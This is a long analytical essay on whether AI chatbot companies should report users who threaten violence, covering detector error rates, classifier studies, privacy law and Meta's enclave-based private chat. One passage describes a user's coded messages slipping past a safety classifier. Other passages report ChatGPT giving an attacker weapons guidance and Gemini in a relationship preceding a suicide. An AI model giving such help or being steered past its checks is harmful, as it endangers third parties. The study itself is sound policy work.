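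OpenAI could therefore report the planned shooting even if chatbot conversations had the same protection as the therapy sessions Altman compares them to. Most American states let therapists and lawyers disclose such a plan, and many require therapists to act on it. An "AI privilege" that prevented the report would give users more confidentiality than patients and clients have.

Treating chatbot conversations like therapy would also take away some of OpenAI's present freedom. OpenAI's privacy policy uses the phrases "rights or property" and "in our sole discretion", but a therapist could not report the faked burglary to protect the clinic's rights or property, or have sole discretion over when to tell the authorities about a patient. If the federal rule for therapy applied as well, OpenAI could warn the police about the brother, but prosecutors would have to convict the man without his messages.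 They might manage that if he had driven to the lunch with the pistol, but they would probably have no case if he was still at home on Tuesday night with a gun he was allowed to own.

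## How often are reports mistaken, and do they stop people from confiding?

Even if chatbot users had the same protection as therapy patients, a company could still report a credible threat to kill, so much depends on how well companies can tell which threats are credible. Outsiders have almost no data on this. OpenAI said it made more than 200 referrals in one quarter but did not say how many conversations its staff had reviewed to find them. Bot Mutiny, which went through OpenAI's post separately from Rijo, found no count of banned accounts either.

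The two news stories that OpenAI linked to can show that some reports help, but they can't show what happened after the other 200 or so. OpenAI may not know either, because police have no general duty to tell a company what they found.

### What counts as a mistake

The simplest mistake is to misread the text, for example by taking a chapter of a thriller for a real plan. A reviewer can also correctly see that a user meant a threat when writing it, but wrongly predict that the user would act on it.

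The Palm Beach County case shows how hard it is to classify even a successful report. According to the Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), the man told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI alerted the FBI in May, so at least one of his deadlines had passed without an attack. Nobody can say whether OpenAI's report was correct if a correct report has to stop a killing, but it clearly was if it only has to lead police to a person who needs protection.

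Arrests and dropped cases are poor measures of how often reports are mistaken. Prosecutors dropped the Strasbourg case, but the man may have needed the hospital care that followed. A report that prevents an attack can also look like a false alarm, because no attack happened. A company that publishes an error rate will have to explain what it counted as an error.

### A billion users and a thousand planners

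Dangerous users are so rare that even a very accurate detector will mostly flag harmless people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot has a billion users and that one in a million of them, or 1,000 people, plans an attack in a given year. A detector that catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 990 planners and about a million harmless people.

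The detector flags 990 planners and misses ten. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,999,000 users, which is about a million people. Of the roughly 1,001,000 users it flags, about one in a thousand is planning an attack.

Staff then have to find those 990 among a million others. At ten minutes a case, this would take about 80 people a year of full-time work, which a large company could afford. Accuracy is the harder problem. The table gives results for hypothetical reviewers who recognise 95% of the planners they see and mistake harmless users for planners at various rates.

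| Harmless flagged users whom reviewers wrongly report | Planners reported | Harmless users reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 941 | 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 941 | 1,000 | 48% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 941 | 100 | 90% |

For nine out of ten reports to be right, reviewers would have to clear 9,999 of every 10,000 harmless users the detector sends them. These users would be the hardest to clear, because the detector has already removed the easy cases. The reviewers also read much the same words that misled the detector, so they may well make the same mistakes.

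Lowering the threshold for a report would catch more planners but also accuse more harmless people. Suppose the reviewers in the second row start reporting doubtful cases too, so that they recognise 99% of the planners but wrongly report one harmless user in 100 instead of one in 1,000. They would report about 40 more planners and 9,000 more harmless people, or about 230 harmless people for each additional planner. Someone might accept that ratio if the police only made a phone call and each planner might kill several people, but it would be much harder to accept if each report led to an armed raid.

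The example is simplified. Nobody knows how many chatbot users plan attacks or how accurate the companies' detectors are. The real problem would be worse with people who chat every day, because the detector could be wrong each time. But many detectors produce a score, so reviewers can start with the most alarming cases. The million users the example counts as harmless would also include stalkers, abusive partners and people in crisis, some of whom the police could rightly visit.

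OpenAI's actual numbers are far smaller. At 200 a quarter, it reports about 800 users a year out of hundreds of millions. Even if every report were mistaken, a user's chance of being reported would be tiny. This counts in favour of the present practice, but it doesn't show whether most of the reports are right or how many planners OpenAI misses.

### What tests of detectors have found

Researchers have tested how well software recognises signs of danger in conversations, though mostly of suicide and self-harm. The most realistic test is in *Beyond Simulations*, by Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026). Most of them work for Slingshot AI, whose chatbot Ash offers mental health support. They had a language model read each conversation four times and flag it if it found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in at least three readings. Clinicians then judged 600 randomly chosen conversations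 without knowing which ones the model had flagged.

The clinicians found such signs in six of the 600 conversations, and the model had flagged all six. It had also flagged five of the other 594, so nearly half of its flags were wrong even though it was right about more than 99% of the harmless conversations. Planned attacks must be far rarer than these signs, which appeared in 1% of the sample, so a detector with the same accuracy would be wrong in a much larger share of its flags.

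Stamatis and colleagues also show how a stricter threshold would have affected real conversations. At least one of the model's four readings raised an alarm in 576 of 10,000 conversations from September 2025. Requiring three alarms would have cut that to 258 and still caught all three conversations in which clinicians found that a user had mentioned self-harm and Ash had not offered crisis resources. A stricter threshold can therefore remove many false alarms while missing few dangerous conversations, at least when the dangerous messages are fairly clear. But one user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and how close it was, and Ash's separate safety classifier missed the coded messages. A person planning an attack could use a code on purpose to avoid detection.

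In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that flags messages about crises, including violence towards others. The filter belongs to Verily, a health technology company where most of the researchers work. They tested it on 1,800 simulated messages, half of which described a crisis. It caught 99% of the crises and correctly passed 99.2% of the other messages. The researchers calculated that if 2% of real messages involved a crisis, about 72% of the filter's flags would be right. If only one message in a million did, about one flag in 8,000 would be right at the same error rates.

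OpenAI's public moderation tool, run on the same messages, wrongly flagged only one harmless message but missed 523 of the 900 crises. This illustrates the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases, but it does not measure OpenAI's referral system, because the company may use something quite different to look for threats in ChatGPT.

The Verily test was also easier than filtering real conversations. Its harmless messages covered topics such as appointments, insurance and diets, and about 91% of its crisis messages were explicit. A filter for threats has to distinguish murder plans from harmless messages that resemble them, such as murder mysteries. When Nelson and colleagues tried their filter on human-written messages from another collection, it wrongly flagged about 14% of the harmless ones.

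*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) looked more directly at violence, testing whether a language model could recognise users' violent thoughts, but it used only 20 items from real chat logs. The model flagged all eight items that the majority of human readers had identified, and wrongly flagged two of the other 12.

All three tests measured whether software recognises what a person has expressed. None followed users to see who later hurt someone, which a company has to predict when it decides whether to call the police. People are not reliable at this either. Nelson and colleagues cite research in which clinicians detected psychiatric crises only slightly better than chance. *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (2025) notes that people often disagree about what counts as violent content and that language models struggle with the offline context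 of a conflict. OpenAI staff disagreed about the Tumbler Ridge account after reading the same messages.

### Novelists, angry people and frightened parents

In its April notice, OpenAI acknowledged that people talk about violence in fictional, historical, political and personal ways, and that its automated systems may miss "intent or nuance". Human reviewers can correct some of these errors more easily than others.

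Fiction is often the easiest to recognise, because a novelist's conversation usually includes drafts, character names and requests for better dialogue. But an attacker can claim to be writing a novel, so a reviewer cannot clear everyone who mentions one. Researchers and journalists raise the same difficulty when they ask how a past attacker obtained his weapons. Jokes are harder to recognise, since the user has no reason to tell a chatbot that he is joking.

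Venting may be the hardest to assess, because the words can be identical to those of someone who will act. A man who has just lost custody of his children may write that he wants to kill the judge and mean it for only an hour.

Intrusive thoughts can also mislead a reviewer. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have unwanted thoughts of harming someone they love. The thoughts horrify them, and clinicians do not regard the thoughts alone as a sign that the person will be violent. A new mother with this condition might ask a chatbot every night whether she could stab her baby, because she wants to hear that she won't. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical argument that chatbots may reinforce such reassurance-seeking. OpenAI looks for patterns across conversations, which helps it find a stalker who keeps bringing up the same woman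 for two months. The same method could make the frightened mother look more dangerous each time she asks.

### What the errors cost

If a company fails to report someone who is planning an attack, people may die, and the company can't undo that later. The eight people killed in Tumbler Ridge are the main reason to accept some false reports. But a report saves lives only if the person would have carried out the attack and the police can stop them, so not every unreported plan leads to a preventable death.

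The harm from a false report depends largely on what the police do with it. A phone call may be merely unpleasant, but an armed visit to a person in a mental health crisis can be fatal. The *Washington Post* counted fatal police shootings in the United States from 2015 to 2024 and found signs of mental illness in about a fifth of the people killed. Only a very small share of police visits end in a shooting, but people whom a company reports over disturbing messages are more likely than most to be in distress. Cheon and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Mason Marks, who warned in 2019 that automated detection of suicide risk on social media could lead to confrontations with police and unnecessary involuntary hospitalisation.

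Even a justified report can harm the user. The man in Palm Beach County posted $100,000 bail and lost his job at an investment bank, according to 박. Few people would object to that, since he was stalking someone. But an innocent person could also lose a job if the employer heard about the arrest before the police cleared him. False reports also take officers' time away from real threats.

Even if companies kept the same thresholds for reporting, police could reduce these harms by sending a mental health worker with an officer, or by checking for a gun licence and a history of violence before they visit. A company could help by including in its report any context that suggests the conversation was harmless. A safer police response would strengthen the case for reporting doubtful conversations.

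### Searches after the Snowden revelations

Reporting could also affect people who are never reported, if it stops them from telling chatbots about violent thoughts. The best-known evidence for this "chilling effect" comes from June 2013, when the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed how extensively the US government monitored the internet.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries before and after Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. They had asked people to rate how likely each term was to get them into trouble with the government. Searches for the terms rated riskier fell by a few per cent relative to the others.

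The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found a larger effect on Wikipedia. He counted monthly views of 48 terrorism-related articles from January 2012 to August 2014. Views dropped by roughly 20 to 30% after the revelations, depending on the measure, and the trend changed from rising to falling. The estimate is open to doubt because the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the drop. In a later survey by Penney, most respondents said knowing about government monitoring would make them more careful about what they searched for.

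The two studies of behaviour are more persuasive than the survey, because people do not always do what they predict. They make it plausible that knowing about surveillance changes what people do online. But they concern governments watching the public, and reading about al-Qaeda is very different from confiding in a chatbot. Someone in a crisis who avoids a chatbot may lose more than someone who avoids a Wikipedia article, because they may have nobody else to talk to at that hour. Cheon and colleagues themselves call this evidence analogical.

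Research on suicidal patients offers a closer comparison to people with a dangerous secret. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Julie Richards and others, which found that fear of coercive intervention can lead people to hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians. This finding supports the decision not to report self-harm cases to the police. It may also apply to people with violent thoughts, though the evidence on therapists' duties to warn was too weak to show whether it does.

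### People who keep talking

Studies of chatbot users suggest that many confide despite their worries. Vecchione and colleagues interviewed 18 people in the United States who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, and eight of them also kept diaries for four weeks. Participants knew about the privacy risks but kept using the chatbots, often because other help was unavailable or too expensive. One could not pay $200 for therapy, and another felt judged by people but not by a machine.

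These interviews are evidence against the idea that users will leave as soon as they worry about their data, but they are weaker evidence about the effects of reporting. The researchers recruited only people who already used chatbots regularly, which excluded anyone whom fear had kept away. People can also keep using a chatbot while withholding what they most need to say. Someone who cannot afford a therapist may keep using a chatbot more because they lack alternatives than because they accept the risk.

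*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) also reports that some participants feared, after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, that the government could subpoena their conversations about abortion or that the chatbot would flag them. Participants still shared sensitive details about their sexual and reproductive health. The paper found no evidence that popular chatbots engage in "proactive surveillance". As a general statement, that is too reassuring, because OpenAI had announced in August 2025 that it scanned for threats to others, though this does not mean it looks for abortions. A user who hears that a company reports some conversations may not know which ones, and may keep quiet about matters it would never report.

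Other research cited by Cheon and colleagues found that users weigh privacy risks against benefits when deciding what to disclose, and that they are more willing to have it shared with third parties under conditions such as informed consent and the removal of identifying details. A referral to the police usually meets neither condition, because the police need to know who the user is and a person planning an attack will not agree to it. But the same users might well make an exception for a planned murder. For example, someone can object to a company sharing her chats and still want it to call the police if her former partner tells the chatbot how he will kill her.

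If reporting does make people more guarded, it could improve safety or worsen it. An attacker who avoids ChatGPT loses its help with planning, but the company also loses a chance to notice him. People who would never hurt anyone lose a place to talk, and how much they lose depends on the chatbot's answers. One Ash user wrote that an urge to cut herself had gone away after a conversation. But Vecchione and colleagues also describe chatbots that validate one side of a story and make people dependent on them, which could do harm if the story is about a grudge.

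Cheon and colleagues cite no study that measured an effect of referrals themselves, and they leave future surveys to find out whether knowing about referral policies makes people less willing to seek help. Companies could investigate sooner. Many users learned in early October, from news stories such as TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026), that Anthropic had reported someone to the police. Anthropic could compare how often users raised violent thoughts, suicidal thoughts and ordinary medical worries before and after that coverage. If only the first two fell, fear of a report would be a likely explanation. A better test would be to show a clear notice about human review and police reports to a randomly chosen group of users, and compare what they confided with what other users confided. Researchers would need only totals for each group, not the conversations.

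## May a law require AI companies to report their users?

American law allows AI companies to report a threat to kill but does not require them to. Congress could require such reports, as it did for child abuse images in 1998. A court could also create a duty by making a company pay damages to the victims of an attack it had failed to report. A legal duty would replace each company's own threshold for reporting with a public one. It would also make the state responsible for the reports under human rights treaties. If the duty forced companies to scan conversations, American courts could treat the scans as government searches.

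### Article 18 of the Digital Services Act

In the EU, chatbot companies may already have such a duty. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a hosting service must promptly inform the authorities of the member state concerned if it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime "involving a threat to the life or safety of a person or persons". It must give them all the relevant information it has, whether the crime has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. A company that breaches this duty can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

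This is a lower threshold than OpenAI's "imminent and credible risk", because a suspicion is enough and the danger need not be imminent. Under the GDPR alone, a provider would struggle to find a lawful basis for reporting the man in Cologne who wrote that he had bought a hunting knife and that someone was going to pay. But if Article 18 applied and a reviewer suspected that he would stab someone, the provider would have to report him, and that duty would be its lawful basis.

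Whether a chatbot is a hosting service is unsettled. The DSA defines hosting as storing information "provided by, and at the request of," a user. OpenAI could argue that people use ChatGPT for answers, not storage, though as with the e-Evidence Regulation, this argument is weaker for saved chats and uploaded files than for temporary chats. It could also argue that its model, not the user, writes half of each conversation. OpenAI lists DSA transparency reports for 2024 and 2025 on its *Trust & transparency* page, so it evidently accepts that the Act covers some of what it does. But that could be ChatGPT's search function, and a search engine is not necessarily a host.

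The duty in Article 18 starts only when a company becomes aware of a possible crime. A reviewer's reading of the message should be enough to establish awareness, but a classifier's flag probably isn't. Article 18 does not require companies to look for crimes. The DSA forbids general monitoring duties, and its recitals add that the regulation gives companies no legal basis for profiling users to identify possible offences.

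### Laws against keeping quiet

Some countries punish individuals who know of a planned crime and keep quiet. Section 138 of the German Criminal Code, for example, can oblige even a psychotherapist to warn of a planned murder. German criminal law punishes people, not companies, so the employee who reviewed the conversation or her manager would risk prosecution. It is doubtful that the section applies to someone working in Dublin or San Francisco.

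In France, anyone who knows of a serious crime and does not tell the authorities risks three years in prison if the crime's effects could still be prevented or limited. Britain has a similar offence for information about terrorism. Under American federal law, by contrast, a person who knows of a felony commits a crime only by actively concealing it.

Legislators wrote these laws with friends, relatives and neighbours in mind, who might learn of a murder plan once in their lives, whereas reviewers at a chatbot company read possible murder plans as part of their job. A reviewer who risked prison for dismissing a real plan, but faced no penalty for reporting a false one, would report nearly everything.

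### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Section 58 would require large chatbot services to submit a "digital safety plan" to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, but the bill would not require chatbot companies to call the police. The plan would have to describe the criteria and processes, "if any", that a company uses to decide whether to tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police or another force that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. It would also have to give the number of such reports, the agencies that received them and the circumstances of each.

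The company would have to publish the plan, leaving out those circumstances and anything else that could harm an investigation. Because of the words "if any", a company without criteria could comply by saying it has none. Canadians would still learn more than they did when OpenAI announced 200 referrals without a breakdown, but they wouldn't learn how many reports were mistaken.

Section 17 comes closer to a duty to report. It requires the Commission to issue guidelines on when companies "should notify" the RCMP, what they should send and how. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. This threshold is low, because a company can have grounds to suspect a risk long before it has reason to expect an attack. The bill does not require chatbot companies to follow the guidelines. But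 a bereaved family could cite them in court as the standard a careful company would have met, and companies might then treat them as binding.

The bill could also lead to a real duty to report later. Under section 52, companies must take whatever measures future regulations prescribe when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and those measures could conceivably include calling the police. Section 12 says the Act does not require companies to search proactively for "harmful content", but that term covers seven categories, such as incitement to violence and the bullying of children, and a private threat against an ex-girlfriend fits none of them neatly. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* says private messaging will stay outside the law, but the exclusion in section 11 applies to social media and other online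 services, not to chatbots.

On 5 December 2026 the bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that the committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists the protection against unreasonable search among the constitutional rights that the bill engages.

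### American bills

Congress has considered a broader duty in the See Something, Say Something Online Act, which Senators Joe Manchin and John Cornyn introduced in 2020 and again in 2021. The bill would have required online services to report "suspicious transmissions" to the Justice Department. It covered both public posts and private messages, and applied to serious drug offences as well as violence and terrorism. Neither version passed. California and New York have since passed companion chatbot laws that require companies to direct suicidal users to crisis services but do not require them to report threats to the police.

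*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), published by a University of Minnesota law journal, argues for a law that requires AI companies to report clear threats, with an independent body of experts to review difficult cases. It concedes that such a law may not settle cases like Tumbler Ridge, where it was unclear whether the threat was credible and imminent.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

American judges may decide whether AI companies have a duty to report users before any legislature does. Victims' families, survivors, the local school district and the British Columbia government have brought 41 lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman over the Tumbler Ridge shooting in a federal court in California. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (Catherine McIntyre, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two employees who reviewed the attacker's account thought the threat was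 credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had a duty like the one the *Tarasoff* ruling placed on therapists, because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including the attacker.

In November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all the suits. It replied to Stacey that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law, and argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. It had earlier tried to move the dispute to Canada, arguing that the cases raised questions of British Columbian law and policy (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). No ruling on the duty to warn is known as of 5 December 2026.

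On 3 December, Judge Corley ordered the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT unsealed, apart from narrow redactions and passages about making weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had invoked the Stored Communications Act, but she found that it had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She ruled only on what OpenAI had proved in a dispute over sealing, so other courts can still hold that the Act covers chatbots. If it does, only Congress, not a state court, could require companies to report more than the Act allows them to disclose.

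The plaintiffs may be able to win without *Tarasoff*. The passages that remain sealed for now contain what the ruling calls "tactical advice and operational guidance" on weapons. A company whose product helped an attacker prepare is in a weaker position than one that only knew about her, because ordinary negligence law already deals with people who carelessly help others do harm.

### Lior's narrow duty

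In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Lior argues that AI companies should have a duty to protect people whom their users endanger. She would apply this duty to conversations that the companies' own systems already flag as dangerous. A court could then decide whether the company acted reasonably once it had enough warning, which is a familiar question for courts, without having to settle the harder question of whether an AI model is a defective product.

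One of her examples is a suit against Google by the father of Jonathan Gavalas, who killed himself after what the complaint describes as a romantic relationship with Gemini. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks, and the company never restricted it. Lior points out that Google could have both limited his access and alerted someone. The duty to protect that she describes is therefore wider than a duty to call the police, and a company might sometimes fulfil it without telling the state anything.

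Lior also recognizes that such a duty could backfire, because a company liable only for what it knows may stop reviewing conversations. She expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance, given the evidence that chatbots can contribute to serious harm. But making companies liable for failing to review conversations would turn a duty limited to flagged conversations into a duty to monitor everyone. Lior wants to keep the duty narrow for that reason, although her article leaves courts to set its limits case by case. Until they did, users could not tell what a company had to report.

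### Volokh, Geist and the civil liberties groups

The law professor Eugene Volokh worries about how far a duty to report could extend. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty*, he asks whether a car would have to report a driver who seems drunk, or a voice assistant a suspicious question. A carmaker contributes to a drunk driver's accident by supplying the car, so existing negligence law could lead it to monitor drivers even without *Tarasoff*. He suggests that courts or legislatures might need to prevent this. Limiting the duty to what a company's employees have already read would address much of his concern, since nobody at the carmaker is watching the driver, but a company that installs a monitoring system for its own reasons would still acquire the duty.

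The law professor Michael Geist, in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that Canada's problem after Tumbler Ridge was secrecy. A minister had to summon OpenAI's executives to find out how the company decided when to call the police. Geist would make companies disclose their standards and publish yearly totals of their reports. If those standards proved too strict, the government could develop uniform ones. Section 58 of Bill C-34 is close to his proposal, but the guidelines in section 17 go further.

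An earlier Canadian proposal also supports Geist's argument. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, he recalls that in 2021 the government proposed proactive monitoring and mandatory reports to the police within tight deadlines. After widespread criticism, its next bill exempted private messages. Geist sees no real difference between a chatbot prompt and an email or a search query. Supporters of a duty to report can reply that OpenAI already scans prompts for threats and has staff read some of them, so the loss of privacy he fears has partly happened. But companies are free to drop this practice, and a legal duty could make it permanent and could spread to email.

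Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian civil liberties group, predicts that Bill C-34's vague duties and heavy penalties will lead companies to report harmless people as a precaution (Epoch Times, *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*). Fines for some offences could reach 5% of worldwide revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater, according to *Bill C-34* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Torys.

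Neilson's reading of section 51 is less convincing. The section would require a chatbot to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill himself or someone else, and to direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. Neilson suggests that the service might be the RCMP. Under the text, however, the chatbot refers the user to the service without sending the conversation to anyone. No employee has to read the conversation either, since the model already processes each message in order to answer it. Neilson's warning about incentives applies better to the section 17 guidelines. A company that reports too little could face a lawsuit and a national scandal, whereas the people it reports by mistake may never find out.

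### What happened with child abuse images

The United States has long had one compulsory reporting system. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, a provider with actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. The provider does not have to search for the material. A large company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that. Even this law does not require providers to report an offence that someone may be planning, though it permits them to.

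OpenAI's 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 average about 700 a day, while it refers roughly two cases a day of threats and other dangers to law enforcement on its own initiative. A chatbot company can therefore run compulsory reporting on a large scale, but these figures do not measure how many of the reports helped a child.

For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford interviewed 66 people about how well the system works, including police officers and staff at NCMEC and the platforms. Officers said they were overwhelmed by the number of reports and could not tell which to investigate first. Two reports could look equally serious although only one would have led them to a child who was being abused. Many reports lacked basic information about the suspect. Others concerned images that people had shared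 as a joke or in outrage, and platforms often failed to label these as such. If a company didn't indicate that an employee had viewed a file, officers might need a warrant to open it.

Mistakes can also be hard to undo. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account.

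Threats would be harder to report well than images. An abuse image is usually illegal in itself, and software can match it against a list of known files. No such list exists for murder plans, and their wording often doesn't show whether the writer is serious. If companies reported nearly as many threats as images, officers would face the same overload with less evidence to judge by, and a real plan could wait unread.

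Legislators have also tried to extend the duty. In 2023 the US Senate's judiciary committee approved the Cooper Davis Act, which would have made platforms report certain drug sales to the Drug Enforcement Administration under a similar system. The bill did not become law, but it gives some support to the fear that a duty to report threats of murder would later be extended to other crimes.

### Two rulings on lawyers

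The European courts have reviewed reporting duties that affect lawyers and their clients, whose relationship is more protected than the one between a chatbot company and its users. *Michaud v. France* (2012) concerned French rules, based on EU law, that required lawyers to report clients they suspected of money laundering. Patrick Michaud, a Paris lawyer, challenged the rules before he had reported anyone. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the duty already interfered with his right to respect for his correspondence, since he had to obey it or risk disciplinary action. By the same reasoning, a law requiring chatbot companies to report users could be open to challenge before any company had made a report.

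The Court ruled unanimously for France and gave two main reasons for finding the duty proportionate. First, the duty covered only work such as property deals and company transactions, not the defence of clients in court. Second, lawyers sent their reports to the head of their bar, who was independent of the state and bound by the same professional secrecy. The head of the bar passed a report to the government's financial intelligence unit only after deciding that it met the legal conditions.

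In *Orde van Vlaamse Balies* (C-694/20, 2022), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a duty that seemed much milder. An EU directive required banks, advisers and other intermediaries to report certain cross-border tax schemes. Lawyers bound by professional secrecy did not have to report, but they had to notify the other intermediaries of their duty to do so. The notice revealed that the client had consulted a lawyer and what the lawyer thought of the scheme. The Court held that the notice was not strictly necessary, because the other intermediaries had to report anyway. Even a small disclosure therefore needs its own justification, and a duty may fail if it gives the authorities little information they would not otherwise get.

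Both judgments rest partly on the special role of lawyers. In a 2024 case brought by Belgian tax lawyers (C-623/22), the Court of Justice declined to extend the 2022 ruling to other professionals with a duty of secrecy. A government could therefore argue that a chatbot company, which has no such duty, deserves even less protection. That argument is fair for the company itself, but a chatbot law would affect many more people than the clients of a profession and would cover diaries as well as property deals. A court would therefore probably still want limits on what companies report and some check on how they decide what to report.

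### Designing a lawful duty

The safest rule would require a company to report a user only when a human reviewer actually believes that the user may kill or seriously injure someone. This rule is clear enough for companies to apply and does not force them to search everyone's conversations. The law should punish only companies that knowingly fail to report, as the law on abuse images does. If it also punished honest mistakes, reviewers might report every doubtful case to protect themselves. Companies might also stop reviewing conversations to avoid the duty, so the law could require them to explain publicly what they do to detect threats, without prescribing their methods.

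Finding an equivalent to the head of the bar is harder. *Closing the Reporting Gap* proposes independent experts, who could fill that role in doubtful cases, while threats that might be carried out within hours would go straight to the police. The experts would be one more group of strangers reading private text, and after *Orde van Vlaamse Balies* a European legislator would have to justify that too. Companies could reduce the intrusion by sending the conversation without the user's name, which the experts could request only after deciding that the police should know. In the United States, a body that Congress created might count as part of the government. A federal appeals court held in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016) that NCMEC counts as part of the government.

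The law could require companies to send only what is necessary and to tell the user afterwards, which are two of the criteria that Cheon and colleagues propose. It should also give the user a way to have a mistaken report erased. The table compares the existing and proposed duties by their trigger, any independent check and what the company sends.

| Duty | What triggers a report | Independent check before the police | What the company sends |
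|---|---|---|---|
| Article 18 DSA | Suspicion of a past, present or likely crime that threatens life or safety | None | All relevant information it has |
| Section 138, German Criminal Code | Credible knowledge of a planned murder or another listed crime | None | Enough for a timely warning to the authorities or the person in danger |
| Bill C-34, section 17 (guidance only) | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury to another person | None in the bill | The regulator will recommend |
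| Lior's duty | Sufficient warning signs in a flagged conversation | None proposed | Courts would decide |

Section 138 has the clearest trigger and requires the least disclosure, but it threatens individual employees with prison and was never meant for a company that reviews threats every day. If Article 18 covers chatbots, it is the most open to legal challenge, because it sets a low threshold for reporting and requires companies to hand over everything relevant. A court would more likely read it narrowly than strike it down, for example by requiring that concrete facts support the suspicion and that companies hand over only what the police need.

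Bill C-34 is the easiest to improve because the committee has not yet amended it. Members could raise the threshold in section 17 from a suspected risk to a reviewer's belief that there is a serious danger, and add an expert panel for doubtful cases. They could also state in section 52 that regulations may not require companies to search conversations or call the police, so that only Parliament could impose those duties.

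If such a panel had existed in June 2025, the Tumbler Ridge account would have been an obvious case for it, because some of OpenAI's reviewers feared real violence and their managers disagreed. The panel might have decided against telling the police, as the managers did, but it would have had no company's interests to protect, and the families would now have a record of its reasons.

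## What if the company cannot read the conversation?

A duty to report a dangerous user works only if someone at the company can find out what the user wrote. A company can avoid finding out by using sealed processing, which means running the chatbot so that the company itself cannot read the conversation. On 13 May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, the first such mode for a mass-market chatbot, for its assistant Meta AI on WhatsApp and in a separate app. Meta promised in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) that "not even Meta" could read the conversations. It was still rolling the mode out in August, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026).

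### From the phone to the enclave and back

WhatsApp encrypts messages between two people so that only their devices can open them. This method does not work for a large AI model, which is too big to run on a phone and has to read the message on a server. Meta therefore lets only a protected part of the server read the message, and shuts out even its own staff. Meta's technical paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes the steps.

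The phone obtains an anonymous pass, which proves that a request comes from a real WhatsApp user without revealing which one. It then contacts Meta through a relay run by another company, Fastly. The relay receives the phone's internet address but cannot read the request, and it removes the address before passing the request on. Meta's system then selects a machine with a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is a part of the hardware whose memory the machine's operators should not be able to read.

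The phone checks what software the enclave is running before it sends any of the user's text. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software, and the phone sends the text only if this fingerprint appears in a log kept by a third company, Cloudflare.

If it succeeds, the phone encrypts the question with a temporary key that only the phone and the enclave hold. The enclave decrypts the question, the model answers it, and the enclave encrypts the answer and sends it back. The enclave stores nothing, so the phone has to send the earlier messages again with each new question. The conversation disappears when the user closes the app or locks the phone.

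Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, call this the closest available equivalent to end-to-end encryption, but not the same thing. The user has to trust the chip makers, the software and the relay. They report that the security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems in the system, eight of them serious, and that Meta fixed those eight before launch. Other researchers have found ways into similar enclaves.

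Outsiders may also have trouble checking Meta's claims. TechRepublic reports that in May the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the public log and found that 30 had only one entry and the other 10 had none. Outsiders cannot use a log that isn't kept up to date to detect a change in the software, though the gaps do not show that Meta could read anyone's chats.

### What the company still learns

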